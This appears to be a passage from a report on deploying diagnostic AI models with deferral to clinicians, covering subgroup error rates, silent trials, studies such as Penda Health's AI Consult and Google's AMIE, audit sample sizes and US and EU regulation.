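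One of the collections contained chest X-rays in which patients with fluid around the lungs often had a medical device such as a tube. A model trained on such images can learn to treat the device as a sign of the fluid. It will then be confidently wrong about a patient who has the fluid but no device. If the model defers its least confident cases, it will keep this error and may defer some cases it had answered correctly.

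Invented numbers make the effect easier to see. A model assesses 900 patients from a large group and 100 from a small one, and defers the cases below a confidence threshold:

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the model decides every case | 90 (10%) | 40 (40%) | 130 (13%) |
| Cases above the threshold | 720 | 50 | 770 |
| Errors among those cases | 18 (2.5%) | 25 (50%) | 43 (5.6%) |

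The overall error rate falls by more than half, but the error rate in the small group rises from 40% to 50%. A stricter threshold might raise it further, because the errors in that group are among the model's most confident answers.

Deferral doesn't always have this effect. CoDoC, for example, narrowed the gap for women over 70. Jones and colleagues found that abstaining helped all groups more evenly when the model was already similarly accurate in each group. A clinic should therefore compare the model's accuracy across groups before adding a deferral rule, and not expect the rule to fix a model that already does badly for some patients.

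Neither service has published enough data to make this comparison. The 461 visits at Cedars-Sinai include 55 Black and 51 Asian patients. Even if reviewers had found no potentially harmful advice among the 55, the true rate for Black patients could be about 5%, nearly twice the overall rate of 2.8%. Zeltzer and colleagues say their sample is too small to look for bias. In Utah, the office has put off examining effects on particular groups of patients until a later stage of the pilot.

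Differences between groups in how often the model defers also matter. If it defers on 20% of English-speaking patients and 60% of those who speak another language, most of the second group will wait longer for care, even if the model makes no errors. The clinicians who see them may also understand them less well. A clinic should report coverage, the model's error on accepted cases and the clinicians' error on deferred cases separately for each group, along with the number of patients in each figure. For small groups, it may have to check every confident decision instead of a sample, or leave those patients' cases to clinicians until it has enough evidence.

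## Trials and monitoring before and after a system goes live

A clinic can find many of these problems while a clinician still sees every patient if it introduces the model in steps. Before each step, the clinic should write down the result that would make it stop.

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Accuracy and confidence on the clinic's own patients | How staff and patients respond to the model | No threshold gives an acceptable error rate and a useful coverage |
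| Local recalibration | Whether corrected confidence holds for later patients | Whether using the model helps anyone | The corrected confidence is wrong for patients who arrived after the correction |
| Supervised pilot | Common faults in real use | Rare harms | Serious errors exceed a number fixed in advance |
| Randomized trial | Whether patients do better or worse than under present care | How a later version of the model would do | The result can't rule out more harm than the clinic agreed to accept |
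| Continuing audit | Whether the error rate has risen | What would have happened without the model | Errors in the random sample reach the alarm level |

Few published studies get beyond the first of these steps. *Large language models in healthcare* reviewed 78 studies of language models. Nine examined a model in real clinical use, six were controlled trials, and nine described monitoring after deployment.

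### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients' cases, but nobody treating them sees its output. The clinic records the model's diagnosis, its confidence and whether the deferral rule would have left the case to the model, and reviewers establish the right diagnosis later. The clinic can use the earlier patients to recalibrate the model and choose a threshold, then test both on the later ones.

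Before a silent trial begins, someone has to decide what happens if the model detects an emergency that the clinicians seem to have missed. Withholding the finding would be hard to defend. One solution is for another clinician to check such cases the same day and for the clinic to report them separately.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious any problem looks. In early 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of its clinicians and ran it silently for the others, who served as the comparison group.

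At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red signal unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the signals, so seeing them was making little difference. Penda then made the tool faster and coached its staff. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the signals and stayed at 40% among those who didn't. Without the group that didn't see the signals, Penda would not have known that the tool was initially helping its clinicians so little.

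The signals also roughly measure confidence in the clinician's decisions. Physicians rated a random sample of visits, and the table gives the share in which they found a clinically meaningful error.

| Final signal | Diagnosis | Treatment | Choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

If a clinic had asked for a second opinion only on red and yellow visits, about one in five of the diagnoses it left unchecked would have contained an error. The colour made no difference to the error rate for the choice of tests. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error (chance-corrected agreement was only 0.23 for diagnoses), so the exact rates are uncertain. Penda also built the signals to help clinicians, not to decide which visits could go unchecked.

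### Google's AMIE with real patients

In a supervised pilot, the model interacts with patients while someone stands ready to intervene. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pilot of AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. Each patient's clinician received the conversation and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, then saw the patient as usual.

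A physician watched every conversation live, with instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm, the patient became very distressed, or the patient asked. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment and reviewed all the data. No conversation had to be stopped during the study, though a supervisor stepped in three times to clarify or correct something.

With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. The patients were also at low risk, because staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems.

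The same arithmetic gives the number of cases a clinic needs before it reduces supervision. To be reasonably sure that the rate of serious errors is below 2%, it needs about 150 cases without a serious error. A limit of 1% takes 300 cases, 0.5% takes 600 and 0.1% takes 3,000. If one serious error occurs, the 1% limit takes about 475 cases instead of 300. As with the renewals in Utah, only cases that the model would have kept should count.

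Eight weeks after the appointments, three internists read the charts of the 98 patients who had attended and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list included that diagnosis for 90% of patients and ranked it first for 56%. The 56% figure matters more for deferral, as the equivalent figure did for o1's lists in the emergency study.

Both figures may be too high. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and many of the clinicians who made those diagnoses had read AMIE's list first. If the list influenced a clinician, the diagnosis in the chart would match AMIE's. The internists couldn't correct for this, even though they didn't see AMIE's output.

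The study also recorded the probabilities that AMIE gave to its diagnoses during the conversation. AMIE's confidence rose as the conversation went on, whether or not its leading diagnosis was right. The researchers' measure of uncertainty did not differ significantly between the 55 conversations in which it was right and the others. With so few patients, the study could have missed a moderate difference. But if the finding holds, a rule based on these probabilities would choose patients for deferral almost at random.

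Google is running a nationwide randomized study with the American healthcare provider Included Health, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

### From fewer errors to better outcomes in Nairobi

The rollout at Penda covered 39,849 visits. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physician raters who did not know which clinicians had the tool. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only 38% of patients answered.

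A trial designed mainly to measure patients' outcomes began four days after the rollout ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with three years of training) to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

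Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjusting was reasonable because one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. But the result changes direction with the adjustment, so it is weak evidence of benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures", although the group with the tool had eight more failures.

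There are several possible reasons why fewer errors on paper did not clearly lead to fewer treatment failures:

- The trial was too small for a modest effect. Its designers had planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR, which wrote the Michigan Public story, that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.
- Clinicians often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as safe and appropriate, at least mostly, but clinicians fully followed only 195.
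- The notes may have improved more than the care. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, and both Penda studies judged diagnoses from the record.
- Some clinicians without the tool may have used it during the rollout. Korom and colleagues found that users learned to avoid red alerts, and any lasting improvement would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that reduces the problem with notes. Health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians who had examined the same patients then compared the draft and revised plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

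The Nairobi trial also shows the limits of small safety checks. Before the rollout, Penda reviewed 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. That result is still compatible with a true rate of unsafe advice of 3%. In the trial, the experts rated 42 of the 1,000 red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The two reviews covered different versions and different kinds of output, so the tool hadn't necessarily got worse.

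### Certified software that saved time

The ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer and colleagues posted as a preprint in August 2026, tested Prof. Valmed, a language model certified in Europe for medical use, on written cases rather than in live care. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three cases of rheumatic disease. Half of the physicians used Prof. Valmed, and the other half used their usual resources.

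Physicians who used Prof. Valmed got 33.3% of the diagnoses right, compared with 35.0% for the others. They took an average of 94 seconds per case instead of 206, but their overconfidence grew from 17 points to 24. Before using Prof. Valmed they were 39% confident and 22% accurate, and afterwards they were 57% confident and 33% accurate.

The software may not have caused the overconfidence, since the group that used ordinary resources was also more confident than accurate. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports no significant difference in confidence between the groups. Three rare diseases are also too few to show how the software would perform in a normal clinic.

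A trial of an older diagnostic program, Isabel Pro, had a similar result with real patients. heise online's *Study: AI does not prevent misdiagnoses* describes the trial, which included 1,204 people who came to four Swiss emergency departments with complaints such as fainting or fever. Doctors used the program for 559 of them.

### A trial of deferral itself

None of the newer studies tested a deferral rule:

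| Study | Setting | Main result | Model's confidence | Who made the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 39,849 visits | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | Colour signals only | Clinician |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 9,691 patients | No significant change in treatment failure | Colour signals only | Clinician |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 100 patients | Right diagnosis at the top of the list for 56% | Recorded, but little related to accuracy | Clinician |
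| ALLIANCE | 82 physicians, three written cases | Same accuracy in less than half the time | No result reported | Physician |

A trial of deferral would compare clinics where the model decides some cases with clinics where clinicians decide them all. It should randomize whole clinics, because deferral changes the work of everyone in a clinic. Unlike the trial in Nairobi, it needs to test whether patients do no worse, because a model that takes over easy cases may be worth having even if patient outcomes don't improve.

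The clinics therefore have to agree on the largest increase in harm they would accept. Suppose that treatment fails for 2% of patients under present care. If deferral makes no difference, a trial needs about 7,300 patients to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise to 3%, and about 29,000 to rule out a rise to 2.5%. (Both figures use a one-sided 5% test and the allowance that Agweyu and colleagues made for patients who share a clinician. Randomizing whole clinics would probably require more.)

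Any harm would be concentrated among patients whose cases the model decides itself, so an average over all patients could hide it. The comparison clinics can run the model without showing clinicians its output, to identify the patients whose cases it would have decided. The trial can then compare those patients with the ones whose cases the model did decide.

### Auditing the cases the model keeps

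After the trial, no clinician routinely looks at the cases the model handles without referral, so the clinic has to check some of them deliberately rather than wait for complaints. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which AI Consult's advice had directly caused harm. But according to the published figures, physicians who rated a random sample of visits found diagnostic errors in about 29% of those with the tool. The reports and the ratings measure different things, and only the random sample gives an error rate.

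The clinic should draw cases at random from all those the model has kept, including those with the highest confidence. Reviewers should judge each case without seeing the model's answer and should contact some of the patients.

The number of cases depends on how small a change the clinic wants to detect. Suppose the trial established an error rate of 2%, and the clinic wants an 80% chance of noticing if it doubles to 4%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of cases is

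$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} + 0.842\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96}}{0.04 - 0.02}\right)^2 \approx 390.$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. In 390 cases, the clinic would expect about eight errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. A practical rule is for the clinic to stop and investigate once it reaches 13 errors.

This number applies only if the clinic knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from an earlier audit of the same size, each audit needs about 900 cases. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, a rise from 2% to 4% looks like a rise from 1% to 2%, and detecting it takes about 790 cases.

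The speed of auditing matters as well as the number of cases audited. Suppose the model keeps 200 cases a week and the clinic audits 20 of them. The clinic would need about 20 weeks to audit 390 cases, and if the error rate had doubled at the start, the model would have made about 80 extra errors by then. Auditing 100 cases a week would cut the delay to four weeks and the extra errors to about 16. A clinic should therefore audit heavily at first and reduce the share later. It should also decide in advance when to test the total, because testing every week makes a false alarm more likely.

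An overall error rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. If the error rate rises from 2% to 12% among a tenth of the patients and stays at 2% among the rest, the overall rate rises only to 3%. Detecting that overall rise takes about 1,400 cases. A random sample of 390 cases would include about 39 from the affected group, with four or five errors among them when the clinic expected at most one. Checking each group separately could therefore reveal the problem much sooner, though if there are many groups, some will look bad by chance.

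### When the clock restarts

All of this evidence comes from one version of the model and one kind of patient. A new version may be more accurate but report confidence differently, so a 90% threshold could let through cases that the old version would have deferred. Changing settings can also matter. For example, turning on thinking mode made one of the models tested on staged case reports answer too early far more often.

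Models can also change during a study. After 50 conversations, the AMIE team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow. They expected little loss of performance and may be right, but their results combine two models. For each model, 50 conversations without a safety stop are compatible with a true safety-stop rate of nearly 6%. Agweyu and colleagues tie their findings to the version of GPT-4o they tested.

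Frequent updates can prevent a clinic from finishing an audit. If the clinic that audits 20 cases a week gets a new version every 12 weeks, it can audit only 240 cases per version, and its chance of noticing a doubled error rate falls from 80% to about 65%. The clinic should either audit more cases each week or refuse some updates.

A clinic doesn't always have to repeat all of its testing when a model is updated. If the model works from written records, the clinic can run the new version on recent cases whose diagnoses it has already confirmed, and examine the cases on which the old and new versions differ. This doesn't work as well for a model that interviews patients, because the new version might have asked different questions, so that kind of model would need a new silent trial or pilot.

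Testing also has to start again when a clinic takes on a new group of patients, for the reasons given in the section on case mix. A clinic that starts to admit children, opens at night or takes over another practice can't count its earlier cases as evidence about the new patients. It should defer all the new patients' cases to clinicians until it has tested the model on enough of them.

### What regulators require

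As of December 2026, neither the main American guidance on decision-support software nor the EU's AI Act specifically asks for evidence of calibration.

In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A model that decides cases without a clinician can't meet this condition and would normally count as a device. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance, revised in January 2026, explains which software is exempt and recommends that developers describe their data and validation results. For devices, the agency can approve a plan for future changes in advance, including the tests an updated model must pass.

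The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, to come with a statement of their accuracy and how the maker measured it, and to allow human oversight. Makers must also monitor the systems after sale. They could include calibration among their measures, but the Act doesn't require it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

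Until then, Europe's existing medical device rules apply, and Prof. Valmed's certification shows that a product can satisfy them without making doctors more accurate. A clinic that wants evidence of calibration will have to ask for it in the contract. It should ask for results by confidence band on patients like its own, the right to keep using a version it has tested, and notice before the maker changes anything.
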